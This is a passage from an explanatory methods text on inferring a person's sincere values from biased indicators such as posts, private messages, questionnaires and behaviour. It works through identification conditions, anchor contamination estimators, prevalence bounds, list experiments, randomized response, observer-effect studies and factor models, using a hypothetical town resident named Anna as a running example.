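Finding an anchor is also hard, because people can act for reasons other than the value being measured. Milli and colleagues rejected the favourite button as a positive anchor because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. People attend church for other reasons too, and even a petition attracts some who love the customs but lose sleep because of the brass band.

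### One measure that is right in the middle

A researcher can claim only that one measure has the right centre, without claiming to know its error rates. This means that, for people at every level of the value, the measure is right on average, at its median or at its mode (its most common score). The economists Yingyao Hu and Susanne Schennach proved in 2008 that three measures can then reveal the whole distribution of a latent variable, even if its relation to the measures is curved and the errors depend on its level.

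Suppose that among residents with a sincere value of 3, 40 percent score 3 in their posts, 35 percent score 4 and 25 percent score 5. The average score is 3.85 and the median is 4, both too high, but the mode is 3. The posts could therefore meet the condition even though 60 percent of these residents exaggerate.

*Identification of Unobservables in Observations* (2022) sets out the version with the mode for a latent variable that takes a limited number of values. It requires three measures that are unrelated to one another once the latent variable is fixed. Two of them must use the same scale as the latent variable. The third can be as crude as a yes-or-no measure, such as whether somebody joins the procession, but the chance of a yes must differ from one level of the latent variable to the next.

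Another condition is injectivity, which *Identification of Multivariate Measurement Error Models* (2025) describes as a known requirement when researchers don't assume a particular form for the distributions. Injectivity means that two different distributions of the sincere value can't produce the same distribution of scores. It fails if residents with values of 1, 2 and 3 all post in the same way, because no number of posts could show how many residents hold each value.

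Repetition doesn't always restore injectivity. If the questionnaire reflects only the sum of sincere value and self-image, asking three times leaves the two mixed.

If these conditions hold, the data determine how many levels the latent variable has, how common each level is and how people at each level answer, but not which sincere value each level represents. For example, the researcher might find a group that mostly scores 4 without knowing whether its members' sincere value is 4, or is 3 and they habitually add a point. Under the assumption about the mode, the researcher takes their sincere value to be 4.

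The assumption therefore can't be tested with the same data. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026) states more generally that if every measure passes through the same smooth, order-preserving transformation, the result looks exactly like a redefinition of the latent variable.

### Which of the four indicators could qualify?

Behaviour is the least suitable anchor, because attendance and importance have no natural common scale. Going to church 20 times a year doesn't naturally translate into an importance rating of 3 or 4, and any conversion table would need its own justification.

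Public text can meet the condition at the mode if most people are candid and a minority exaggerates a lot. It probably can't meet the condition on average, because the town's audience pushes nearly everyone in the same direction.

The errors in private text might average out across the town as a whole, but not among residents who value tradition equally. Some correspondents admire tradition and others mock it, but people tend to choose correspondents who resemble them. Residents who value tradition highly would therefore write mostly to admirers, and those who value it little would write mostly to mockers.

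The questionnaire is the most natural candidate, because the researcher can define the sincere value on the same six-point scale. But its average can't be right at every level if people make errors, because residents whose sincere value is 6 can only err downwards and those at 1 can only err upwards. The mode can still be right at both ends, as long as the correct answer is the most common one. An anonymous questionnaire with a correct mode is the most believable version of the assumption, but it still fails if most people at some level have the same flattering view of themselves. The other measures must also be free of that view, and this requirement is at least as hard to meet.

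### When the anchor shares the bias

Another approach tries to estimate how strongly the anchor's errors correlate with those of the other measures. It comes from work on language models that grade other models' answers. Such graders can share errors, and researchers often check them against an outside reference, such as human ratings, whose errors they assume are unrelated to the graders'. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026) replaces that assumption with an estimate.

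In the town, posts and the questionnaire can play the graders, while messages and behaviour play the anchors. With V for the sincere value and B for the shared bias, and leaving out averages, the model is

**posts or questionnaire = V + B + error**

**anchor k = V + aₖ × B + error**

Here aₖ is how strongly anchor k picks up the bias, with zero for a clean anchor. V, B and the errors are unrelated to each other. If v and b are the variances of V and B, the covariances are

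- K = v + b between posts and the questionnaire
- Mₖ = v + aₖ × b between either of them and anchor k
- P = v + a₁ × a₂ × b between the two anchors.

Solving for v gives

**v = (K × P − M₁ × M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂)**

Suppose K is 0.80, M₁ is 0.56, M₂ is 0.65 and P is 0.53. Then v = 0.06/0.12 = 0.50 and b = 0.30, so the bias affects messages at 0.2 of its full strength and behaviour at 0.5. A researcher who had trusted the messages would have set v to 0.56 and concluded that the bias affected behaviour at 0.375 of its full strength.

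Sunkavalli measures an anchor's contamination by the correlation between its error and the shared bias. In simulations, the true contamination of one anchor was 0.5, while the contamination of the other, which the researcher trusted, rose from zero to 0.6:

| Contamination of the trusted anchor | Estimate for the other anchor (true value 0.5) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.502 |
| 0.2 | 0.411 |
| 0.4 | 0.270 |
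| 0.6 | −0.002 |

In the last row a badly contaminated anchor looks perfectly clean. Sunkavalli's estimator gave 0.501 throughout.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that a fully shared bias is invisible. The formula relies on the assumption that V enters all four measures with equal strength and B does not. If an anchor picks up the bias at full strength (aₖ = 1), the denominator is zero and there is no estimate. If a second bias enters all four measures equally, the result includes it as part of V, with no sign of the error. In the example, 0.20 of the 0.50 could be self-image.

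Posts and church attendance are unlikely to be equally strong measures. In the earlier town example, posts, questionnaire, messages and behaviour have loadings of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and there is no shared bias. Averaging the two graders' covariances with each anchor, as Sunkavalli does, gives K = 0.42, M₁ = 0.325, M₂ = 0.26 and P = 0.20. The formula then gives v = −0.014, which would mean that all the agreement comes from bias, when in fact all of it comes from the sincere value.

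Sunkavalli calls the assumption of a single shared bias untestable, but provides tests for some ways the model can fail. One test is that with three or more graders, the covariances between them should all be equal. Both sets of real data failed this test. In the first, three people rated the coherence of 431 stories. In the second, six language models graded 499 answers to mathematics and science questions, and Sunkavalli added artificial anchors with contamination set at 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The estimates of that contamination were 0.887, 0.960 and 1.026, the last of which is impossible for a correlation. Sunkavalli therefore presents the estimator as a tool that still needs suitable data.

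If all the scores are ordinal, giving an order but not equal steps, no number of anchors can reveal the contamination. Sunkavalli constructs two cases with identical correlations, but an anchor's contamination is 0.30 in one and 0.80 in the other. This result rules out the most obvious use in the town, because answers from "not like me at all" to "very much like me" are ordinal, as are most scores given to texts by hand. To reveal the contamination, at least three anchors would need finer units, such as hours or money.

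### Letting the strongest factor win

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses no anchor. Its method, also for language models that grade, assumes that scores are affected by quality and by one or more confounders (shared influences other than quality). It is designed to separate quality from the confounders using the relationships among many graders' scores.

The version for continuous scores starts from the inverse covariance matrix, which shows how strongly two graders are related when all the others are held fixed. The method splits this matrix into a sparse part and a low-rank part. The sparse part is mostly zeros and represents direct links between particular graders. The low-rank part is built from a few patterns and represents the latent factors. The method takes the strongest of these patterns as quality and treats the rest as confounders.

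The proof that this method recovers the factors assumes that they are independent and differ in strength, and that their patterns of links to the graders (here, the indicators) are orthogonal. Two patterns are orthogonal if multiplying their links to each indicator and adding the products gives zero. If the sincere value pushes every indicator up, all its links have the same sign, so an orthogonal bias must push some indicators up and others down. The bias that most needs removing, a wish to look traditional that raises posts, messages, answers and attendance together, does not meet this condition.

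Another version, for factors that each take only two values, uses how three groups of scores vary together. It does not require the orthogonality condition, but it does require the three groups to be independent once quality and the confounder are fixed.

Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 12 public datasets, with 11 to 20 language models as graders. On the six datasets with numerical scores, its error was on average 17 percent lower than that of a simple average. The other six had yes-or-no or either-or judgements, and one of the method's two versions was the most accurate method on five of them. But the two versions could differ widely. On SHP, a dataset of human preferences, one had an accuracy of 0.695 and the other 0.543, compared with 0.634 for the simple average. Someone without the right answers wouldn't know which version to use.

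The results are good evidence that quality was usually the strongest shared influence on these graders. There is less reason to expect a person's sincere value to be the strongest shared influence on measures of it. If respectability accounts for more of the agreement than the sincere value does, the rule will label respectability as the value and discard the sincere value as a confounder. Zhao and colleagues recommend a small set of human-rated examples for cases where the rule may fail, but this means relying on a trusted signal again.

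### A range in place of a number

A researcher who can't defend an exact claim about an indicator may still be able to defend a rough one, such as that at least 70 percent of the people who hold a view admit it. Rough claims give bounds, the lowest and highest answers compatible with the data.

Suppose the question is how many residents think the town should give up the procession, an unpopular view. Let p be the share who say so in a questionnaire. Its sensitivity, Se, is the share of holders who say yes, and its specificity, Sp, is the share of non-holders who say no. The people who say yes are candid holders and non-holders who wrongly say yes:

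**p = prevalence × Se + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − Sp)**

Solving for the prevalence gives

**prevalence = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)**

This requires Se + Sp to exceed 1, which means holders are more likely than non-holders to say yes. Let p be 0.45, or 135 of the 300 residents. Suppose Se lies between 0.7 and 1, because some holders hide the view, and Sp lies between 0.95 and 1, because few people would claim it falsely.

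| Sensitivity | Specificity | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.64 |

The view therefore has between 126 and 193 supporters, and the researcher can't tell whether they are a majority. The researcher can use a sensitivity analysis to find which assumptions would settle the matter. If specificity is 0.95, the supporters are a majority whenever sensitivity is below 0.85. The question is then whether more than 15 percent of the supporters hide their view, which people who know the town can at least discuss.

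Bounds also help us judge claims about change. Suppose the share who say yes rises from 0.45 to 0.55 in ten years. The range for the true share is now 0.53 to 0.79, which overlaps with the earlier range, so support may not have grown at all. But if sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same, whatever they are, true support must have risen by between 10 and 15 percentage points. The conclusion therefore depends on whether people have become more candid.

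### What survives when errors depend on each other

These bounds don't require the indicators to be independent, so they suit people whose self-image affects everything they write. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) studies the general case, in which any number of yes-or-no reports may have errors that depend on each other in any way. The paper is about language models used as classifiers, but the mathematics applies to any reports.

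Without further restrictions, the prevalence of a value can be anything from 0 to 1. People who hold the value and people who don't might give the same mixture of answers, in which case the answers carry no information about prevalence and every prevalence fits. A minimum for sensitivity and specificity from an outside source helps. Assuming only that holders are at least as likely as non-holders to say yes doesn't help, because the two groups could still be equally likely to say it.

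With several indicators, the researcher can calculate a range from each and keep the overlap. Chen and colleagues applied this to three language models that labelled 1,000 texts as toxic or not. Experts had found 65 percent of the texts toxic. When they used each model's own error rates as limits, the range was 50 to 71 percent. When they kept only the average error rates and the number of models that had labelled a text toxic, the range widened to 35 to 73 percent. The town's researcher should likewise record which channels reveal a view, not just how many.

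The limits in that example came from the experts' labels. Sincere values have no such labels, so the limits must come from judgement or from experiments that vary the pressure to hide a view. Chen and colleagues also lowered their limits to allow for sampling error, which widened the range to 47–74 percent. Uncertainty about how candid people are would usually widen it much more.

### Counting everyone who lets it slip

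If people hide an unpopular view but never pretend to hold it, everyone who expresses it in any channel sincerely holds it. Suppose 45 residents oppose the procession in their posts, 75 in their messages and 60 in the questionnaire, for a total of 120 people when each person is counted once. Then at least 40 percent of the town opposes the procession, however the channels are related and however many opponents hide their view. There is no upper limit, because everyone else might be hiding the same view.

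The result depends on the assumption that nobody feigns the view. If up to 5 percent of non-holders would express it in at least one channel, Chen and colleagues' formula lowers the minimum from 40 percent to (0.40 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 37 percent. Adding channels finds more holders but also gives non-holders more chances to say yes. With four channels and a false positive rate of up to 5 percent in each, as many as 20 percent of non-holders might say yes at least once, which would lower the minimum to 25 percent.

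A view that is unpopular in the town may still be popular with a particular reader. If Anna writes, just to please her sister, that the town should give up the procession, the researcher will wrongly count her as holding that view.

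## Can changing the pressure to distort expose the sincere value?

The methods so far work with whatever distortions people happen to introduce. A researcher can also make the distortions vary on purpose, or look for occasions when they varied by accident. Anna's sincere value doesn't depend on who is reading, so if her score changes with the audience, the change is due to distortion or chance. With enough such changes, the researcher may be able to work out what she would say under no pressure.

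### Informants who err in opposite directions

In 2003, Kraemer and colleagues proposed a design of this kind for research on children's mental health, where parents, teachers and the children themselves often disagree. *Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* (2022) explains that they compared informants to navigation satellites, which can't locate a building if they are all in the same place, however good each one is. Informants should likewise differ in known ways. The two that matter are the context in which they see the person (such as home or elsewhere) and their perspective (the person's own or somebody else's).

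Suppose the sincere value Anna places on tradition is 3, and a researcher collects two accounts of it from her and two from people who know her. A public setting raises every account by 1 point, and a private setting lowers it by 1. Apart from the setting, Anna's own accounts are 0.5 too high, and other people's are 0.5 too low.

| | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| Anna describes herself | 4.5 (posts) | 2.5 (messages) |
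| An acquaintance describes her | 3.5 (a customer) | 1.5 (her sister) |

The four scores average 3 because each distortion is added twice and subtracted twice. Three of the scores would be enough to find this value. Half the difference between posts and messages gives the effect of the setting, half the difference between posts and the customer's account gives the effect of perspective, and subtracting both effects from the posts' score leaves 3. The fourth score provides a check. If the two effects simply add up, the diagonals of the table must have equal sums, and they do (4.5 + 1.5 = 2.5 + 3.5).

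Now suppose that everyone in town, including Anna and her sister, thinks of bakers as traditional people, which adds half a point to all four scores. The scores become 5, 3, 4 and 2, and their average is 3.5. The effects of setting and perspective are the same as before and the diagonals still agree, so nothing in the table shows that the answer is now wrong.

Opposite but unequal distortions cause the same problem. If the private setting lowers scores by only 0.4, the average is 3.3, and the data are identical to what we would see if the setting moved scores by 0.7 in each direction and a common bias added 0.3. The researcher therefore has to know that the opposed distortions are equally strong, which is much more than knowing their directions.

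With many people, Kraemer and colleagues' method uses principal component analysis to replace the informants' reports with the same number of uncorrelated weighted sums. The first sum should capture the trait, with all informants weighted in the same direction, and the other two should capture context and perspective. The scores average zero by construction, so they can rank residents but can't show how much the town values tradition. If the informants share a bias that varies between residents, the trait score will include that bias.

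*Integrating multi-informant reports of youth mental health* first tested whether the three sums measure what they are named for. 134 adolescents and their parents filled in six questionnaires on social anxiety and related problems. Strangers filled in the same questionnaires after watching recordings of each adolescent talking to research staff who posed as unfamiliar peers. The trait score correlated at 0.51 with trained observers' ratings of anxiety in those conversations, the context score at 0.24 and the perspective score at 0.02. Parents' reports of conflict at home were related to the context and perspective scores (−0.27 and 0.25) but not significantly to the trait score.

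This pattern fits the theory, but part of it was bound to appear. Whenever three reports all correlate positively, the first component gives them all weights of the same sign, and each of the other two gives some informants positive weights and others negative ones. The outcomes also came from the same sources as the reports. The trained observers rated the same conversations that the strangers had watched, and the parents who reported conflict had also filled in the questionnaires. None of the outcomes could reveal a bias common to all three informants.

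*Integrating Multiple Informants' Reports* tested the trait score on 127 adolescents, and the later paper cites it as evidence that such scores predict outcomes better than simple averages. But an inflated score can also predict well if the inflation is related to the outcome.

### Varying the wording by experiment

Informants' biases are hard to know in advance, so some survey researchers create the distortions themselves. In *Estimating stochastic survey response errors using the multitrait-multierror model*, Cernat and Oberski extend the multitrait-multimethod design by varying three sources of error at once. They asked six questions about immigration, each in eight versions. The statement was positive or negative (Britain should allow "more" or "fewer" people to come), the scale had 2 points or 11, and either "agree" or "disagree" came first. These changes were meant to alter social desirability,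 the effect of the answer scale, and acquiescence (the tendency to agree with any statement).

The 2,314 respondents belonged to a British household panel. Nobody could sensibly answer the same question eight times, so each respondent answered all six questions in two of the eight versions, one at the beginning of the interview and the other about 30 minutes later, on average, at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the versions and their order.

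The model for an answer is

**answer = attitude ± acquiescence ± social desirability + scale effect + error**

The version of the question determines each sign, and the scale effect applies only to the 11-point versions. Because the researchers know which version each person received, they can fix these loadings in advance instead of estimating them from the correlations. In the simplest case, one version yields T + S and another yields T − S, where T is the attitude and S is the distortion. T is then half the sum of the two answers, and S is half their difference.

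Changing the order of "agree" and "disagree" moved the average answer by 0.25 standard deviations, and changing the direction of the statement moved it by 0.18. People also differed in how strongly each source of error affected them:

| Source of differences between people | Estimated variance |
|---|---|
| Attitudes (six questions) | 4.09 to 9.44 |
| Effect of the 11-point scale | 0.87 |
| Acquiescence | 0.42 |
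| Social desirability | 0.30 |

Random error was the largest source of unreliability. The 2-point questions were more reliable than the 11-point ones, which were also more affected by social desirability.

S measures only the part of the distortion that changes with the wording, so the last row does not show that few people distort their answers about immigration. Someone who wants to seem tolerant can reject "fewer" as readily as he accepts "more". He then overstates his tolerance equally in both versions, and the overstatement becomes part of the model's estimate of his attitude. The same thing happened to the common half point in Anna's table.

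Cernat and Oberski's own checks also give reason for caution. Their social desirability factor was unrelated to scores on a separate questionnaire about socially desirable responding, or to whether another person was in the room. It was slightly higher in face-to-face interviews, as one would expect, and among people with degrees. They acknowledge that the wording may not have manipulated social desirability very effectively.

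The panel repeated the experiment in its next two yearly waves. The effect of the answer scale on a person had almost no stability from one year to the next, acquiescence had some (a coefficient of about 0.4), and social desirability was nearly constant (about 0.9). Distortion from social desirability therefore probably won't average out over the years.

### Hiding the answer from the researcher

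Another way to reduce the pressure is to prevent anyone from knowing what a particular person answered. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and colleagues (2021), in *No magic bullet*, note that research on attitudes to immigration relies mostly on direct questions, so the size of the social desirability bias is largely unknown. They used the item-count technique, better known as a list experiment, to estimate anti-immigrant sentiment in Andalusia.

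In the town, the sensitive view might be that the procession should end. The researcher randomly splits the residents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I own a dog", and each person reports only how many are true. The other group sees the same four plus "I think the town should give up the procession". If the first group averages 1.80 and the second 2.15, the difference of 0.35 means 35 percent hold the view.

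That calculation assumes that the fifth statement doesn't change how people respond to the other four, and that those who hold the view include it in their count. The second assumption is least likely to hold for a resident to whom all five statements apply, since a count of 5 reveals that he holds the view. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements that are unlikely to all be true of the same person.

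Privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, two groups of 150 give a standard error of nearly 12 percentage points, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 12 to 58 percent. Reducing the standard error to 3 points would take about 2,200 people in each group, but the town has only 300 adults.

Randomized response uses chance in a different way. Each resident secretly rolls a die before answering whether the procession should end. On a 1 he must say no, on a 6 he must say yes, and on anything else he tells the truth. If everyone follows the rules,

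**share who say yes = 1/6 + 4/6 × share who hold the view**

When 40 percent say yes, the share who hold the view is again 35 percent. With 300 residents the standard error is about 4 points, much smaller than for the list. But this method demands more of residents, because someone who loves the procession has to say he wants it gone if he rolls a 6, and some will refuse.

*An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2016) compares such methods against a known result, which is rarely available. In 2011, Mississippi voters rejected an anti-abortion measure in a referendum. The researchers later surveyed people about their votes using a direct question, a list experiment, randomized response and an endorsement experiment, which tests whether people rate something differently when they learn that one side of the dispute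 supports it. The direct question substantially understated the vote against the measure. All three indirect methods came much closer to the official count, and randomized response and the endorsement experiment had the least bias.

This is the best evidence for these methods, because the estimates were checked against an official count rather than another questionnaire. It applies only partly to sincere values. A person who voted no knows that he did, and needs only privacy to admit it. But a resident who wrongly believes that he loves the old customs will still give the wrong answer, even if he rolls the die and follows the rules in complete privacy. The official count was also a total, so it could confirm the estimated share of no votes but not who had cast them.

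Neither method reveals much about one person, and a method that revealed more would protect that person less. If Anna reports that three statements are true of her, the researcher doesn't know which three. If she says yes after rolling the die, the probability that she holds the view rises from 35 percent to 73 percent, since people who hold the view say yes five times in six and everyone else says yes one time in six.

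The group estimate can still improve the other measures. Suppose 20 percent of residents say in an ordinary questionnaire that the procession should end, but randomized response puts the share at 35 percent. If nobody falsely claims the view or hides it from himself, the questionnaire's sensitivity is 0.20/0.35, or about 57 percent. The bounds in the previous section needed such a figure from outside the data.

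### What happens to text when observation changes

Researchers who work with text depend on occasions when the audience changed. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States, provides an unusually clean example. The committee had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff prepare the minutes. Members believed that staff recorded over the tapes, and didn't know that staff kept written transcripts. They found out in October 1993, when the committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed the transcripts under pressure from the Senate. The central bank soon agreed to publish past and future transcripts after a five-year delay.

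In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2014) used transcripts from 1987 to 2006 to compare what members said before and after this discovery. To measure which subjects each member talked about, they used a topic model, a program that groups words that often occur together into themes. They expected publication to matter most to members with little experience at the central bank, who still had reputations to make, so they compared the change in those members with the change in their senior colleagues.

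In the debate on interest rates, the less experienced members became more cautious. They interrupted less, asked fewer questions, kept to fewer topics and sounded more like Greenspan. But in the earlier discussion of the economy, they covered more topics and cited more figures and staff briefings, apparently because they had prepared better. Hansen and colleagues also measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced the others. The less experienced members gained influence, which suggests that their contributions became more informative overall.

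The study is strong evidence that an audience changes what people say. It also shows why a researcher can't treat the whole difference between the earlier and later texts as distortion, because publication made members guard their words but also gave them a reason to learn more. In the town, a resident who knows that neighbours will read his posts may look up the history of the procession and write about it knowledgeably without being insincere.

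Comparing new members with senior members removes the effects of other events that affected everyone in 1993, but it also removes any caution that both groups adopted to the same degree. Members were also under pressure in the meetings before 1993, since each spoke in front of Greenspan and the rest of the committee.

Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Observer Effect in Social Media Use*, studied how people's behavior on Facebook changes when researchers start reading their posts. The 572 participants agreed to share their posts from an average of 82 months before they joined the study and 5 months after. When they wrote the older posts, they did not know that researchers would read them. The study had no comparison group, because recruiting one would also have told its members about the observation. Saha and colleagues instead used each group's earlier posts to forecast what it would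 have posted, and treated departures from the forecast as the effect of observation.

They sorted participants into five groups by personality and ability, and the groups reacted differently:

| Group, as the researchers describe it | Number of posts compared with the forecast |
|---|---|
| Routine-oriented | 44 percent lower for two weeks, then close to the forecast |
| Emotionally stable and innovative | 26 percent lower for two weeks, then close to the forecast |
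| Withdrawn, disagreeable and prone to stress | 17 percent higher over 100 days |
| Positive, friendly and well-balanced | 24 percent higher over 100 days |

The fifth group showed no such clear change in the number of posts. Most participants used fewer first-person pronouns, which the researchers read as a sign that they shared less about themselves. The withdrawn group posted more but wrote less about friends, family and home.

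Saha and colleagues repeated the analysis with 150 false joining dates to check that such departures aren't common. They found significant changes for at most two of the false dates in any group, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Something else that happened around the time people joined could still explain the departures, since only a comparison group could have ruled that out.

If the results are right, no single correction for being observed would suit everyone. Lowering all scores by the average effect would make some people's scores less accurate. More encouragingly, two of the groups returned to normal within two weeks, which suggests that some people stop thinking about a silent observer. But the reactions of the town's customers and neighbours would keep reminding Anna that they are there.

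Both studies rely on a change that the researchers didn't assign at random. In *How Does Self-Presentation Concern Relate to Language Use in Online Social Networking?*, Kovaz (2015) instead ran an experiment. He asked Facebook and Twitter users to write a new post, and reminded them of either the social or the professional contacts who might see it. The reminders didn't change how long people took or the language they used. Kovaz measured language with LIWC, the word-counting program that Hogan used, in categories such as emotion, swearing, money and religion. People who worried more about their self-presentation didn't write differently from others either.

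Audiences may still have an effect despite this null result. Anyone who posts regularly may already have colleagues and friends in mind, in which case a reminder adds no pressure. Word counts are also crude. As Kovaz points out, LIWC gives "I am very happy" and "I am not happy" the same score for positive emotion. In the town, a count of religious words would not distinguish a resident who praises the church from one who complains about its bells. The experiment does show that a researcher can't assume an attempt to change the pressure has succeeded, because if it hasn't, identical scores in the two conditions will look like evidence of sincerity.

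### People whose choices don't change

Economists face a similar problem when people choose differently for reasons that shouldn't matter, such as the order of options on a form. In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) start from several rankings the same person gives in different circumstances. They assume that a mental process distorts one underlying ranking, and they specify which rankings the process could produce from each possible underlying ranking. A ranking is a candidate for the underlying one if the process could have produced all the observed rankings from it.

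Suppose Anna ranks three uses for the town's money. On the town's page she puts the procession first, the library second and the football pitch third. To her sister she puts the library first, the pitch second and the procession last. Assume that her audience affects only where she puts the procession. If an audience can move it by at most one place, only one sincere ranking fits both answers: library, procession, pitch. If audiences can only raise it, by any number of places, her sincere ranking must put it last. If they can move it anywhere, it could be first, second or third. What the researcher can conclude from the two rankings therefore depends on how far, and in which direction, they assume an audience can move the procession.

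*Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2020) studies groups of people who each choose between two options. Its example is pension plans that employees either join automatically or have to sign up for. Someone who would end up in the plan either way presumably wants to be in it.

Suppose the researcher asks the town's residents whether to keep the procession. A random half answer in front of the priest, and 80 percent of them say yes. The other half answer in front of a local comedian who makes fun of the procession, and 50 percent of them say yes. The researcher assumes that the listener doesn't change what people want, and that anyone who would say yes to the comedian would also say yes to the priest. Under these assumptions, 50 percent of the town would say yes to both, 20 percent would say no to both, and 30 percent would say yes only to the priest.

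The next assumption is that people whose answer wouldn't change are giving their real preference. Among these consistent residents, support for the procession is

**0.50 / (0.50 + 0.20) = 71 percent**

The remaining 30 percent have not revealed whether they want to keep the procession. If they all do, support in the whole town is 80 percent, and if none do, it is 50 percent. It is 71 percent only if they support the procession at the same rate as the consistent residents. That is doubtful because people with strong feelings about the procession are probably less easily swayed, so the consistent residents may include more devoted supporters, or more determined opponents, than the rest. Goldin and Reck therefore argue that estimating a whole population's preferences requires knowing how preferences are related to susceptibility, and they develop ways to study that relationship.

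Since each resident answers only once, the researcher knows how many are consistent but not which ones. Asking everyone twice would identify them, but people remember their first answer and like to appear consistent, so their second answer would not be a fair test.

The assumption about consistent people is the most likely to fail for sincere values. A resident who deceives himself about the old ways will say yes to both the priest and the comedian, so the method counts his answers among the most trustworthy.

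### Extrapolating to zero pressure

If the researcher can measure the pressure and not merely change it, a more ambitious step is possible. Suppose a resident scores 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5 on tradition under pressures of 1, 2 and 3. The scores lie on a straight line,

**score = 3.0 + 0.5 × pressure**

and extending the line to a pressure of zero gives 3.0. The researcher has then estimated what the resident would say in a situation that nobody has observed.

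The three scores can't show that the line stays straight below a pressure of 1. Being seen at all may matter more than being seen by many, in which case the score would drop sharply just before zero. A smooth curve can also fit the three scores. Adding k × (p − 1)(p − 2)(p − 3) to the line, where p is the pressure, leaves the scores unchanged for any k, because the added term is zero at pressures of 1, 2 and 3. At zero pressure the term equals −6k, so k = 0.1 gives an estimate of 2.4 and k = −0.1 gives 3.6. A measurement at a pressure of 0.5 would help to rule out some curves, but the shape below 0.5 would still be unknown.

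The result also depends on the units used to measure pressure. Suppose the three pressures stand for 10, 100 and 1,000 readers, so that each tenfold increase in the audience adds half a point. Zero pressure then means one reader, and 3.0 is what the resident would write to that reader. The formula gives no value for an audience of zero, because dividing the audience by ten repeatedly never reaches zero.

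Extrapolating to zero pressure also increases random error, because zero lies outside the range of the measurements. If the scores have independent errors of the same size, the error of the extrapolated value is about 1.5 times that of a single score. With a typical error of 0.5 per score, the estimate for one resident would have a standard error of 0.76 on a scale from 1 to 6. For the average of 300 residents, the standard error would be about 0.04, which is small enough to hardly matter. But a single line fitted to that average would hide any differences like those among the Facebook users, some of whom posted less under observation while others posted more.

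Even if the scores fall on a straight line with no error, extending the line to zero pressure gives the sincere value only if the person answers sincerely when there is no pressure. Suppose the resident's self-image adds half a point to every score, even when he has no readers. His scores are still 3.5, 4.0 and 4.5, and the line still gives 3.0 at zero pressure, but his sincere value is 2.5.

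## How are text, self-report and behaviour combined for one person?

Changing the audience can show which indicators respond to it, even when it can't reveal the sincere value. A researcher can use this in a single model of all four indicators that specifies what affects each one besides the sincere value. Fitting the model to data from the whole town then gives an estimate of Anna's sincere value.

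### A model of the four indicators

Suppose residents exaggerate a little for neighbours and interviewers, so an audience bias A affects both posts and the questionnaire. Suppose also that some residents write in a way that sounds traditional whatever the subject, so a text effect T affects both posts and messages. If every score has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the model is

**posts = λ₁V + αA + τT + e₁**

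**questionnaire = λ₂V + αA + e₂**

**messages = λ₃V + τT + e₃**

**behaviour = λ₄V + e₄**

V is the sincere value, the λs are its loadings, α and τ are the strengths of the two distortions, and each indicator has its own error, e. Anna's wish to please her sister belongs in e₃ because it affects only her messages.

The data can't determine this model until the researcher fixes several things:

- V, A and T each have a variance of 1. They have no natural units, and doubling A while halving α would change nothing.
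- A is equally strong in posts and the questionnaire, and T is equally strong in posts and messages. Each distortion affects only two indicators, so the data contain only the product of its two strengths.
- V, A, T and the errors are all unrelated.
- A doesn't affect messages or behaviour, and T doesn't affect the questionnaire or behaviour.

The units and the equal strengths are conventions that don't affect the conclusions about V. The other restrictions are assumptions about the residents and may be false.

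Six unknowns remain, and the four indicators have six correlations. Take the usual loadings of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, with α = 0.4 and τ = 0.3:

| Pair | Formula | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Posts, questionnaire | λ₁λ₂ + α² | 0.58 |
| Posts, messages | λ₁λ₃ + τ² | 0.44 |
| Posts, behaviour | λ₁λ₄ | 0.28 |
| Questionnaire, messages | λ₂λ₃ | 0.30 |
| Questionnaire, behaviour | λ₂λ₄ | 0.24 |
| Messages, behaviour | λ₃λ₄ | 0.20 |

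The questionnaire, messages and behaviour share only V, so the three-indicator formula gives their loadings. Dividing the correlation between posts and behaviour, 0.28, by behaviour's loading of 0.4 gives a loading of 0.7 for posts. Subtracting V's contribution from the top two correlations leaves 0.16 and 0.09, which are α² and τ².

The answers are right because the restrictions are true in this example, but they are imprecise. With 300 residents and normally distributed scores, the estimate of 0.16 has a standard error of about 0.12, so the researcher couldn't be confident that there is any audience bias.

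Now suppose one restriction is false. Residents join the procession partly to be seen there, so A also affects behaviour, with a strength of 0.2. This raises behaviour's correlation with posts to 0.36 and with the questionnaire to 0.32. The researcher fits the same model as before:

| | True | Estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Loading of posts | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Loading of questionnaire | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Loading of messages | 0.50 | 0.43 |
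| Loading of behaviour | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Audience bias (α) | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The model attributes much of the audience bias to the value, and it still fits perfectly because it has as many unknowns as correlations. Scoring several values, as in the multitrait-multimethod design, would add correlations, which would allow some tests of the model. But a self-image that affects all four indicators in proportion to their loadings would still count as part of V.

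### How writing becomes a score

The model needs a single number for each resident's posts and messages. One method comes from political science, where an ideal point is a person's position on a political scale. Researchers usually estimate ideal points from votes, but *Text-Based Ideal Points* (Vafa, Naidu and Blei, 2020) estimates them from word choice alone.

Their model learns a set of topics from the texts. For each topic it learns how common every word is, and how much the word's use depends on the author's position. In a document about a single topic,

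**expected count of a word = amount of the topic × how common the word is × exp(position × slant)**

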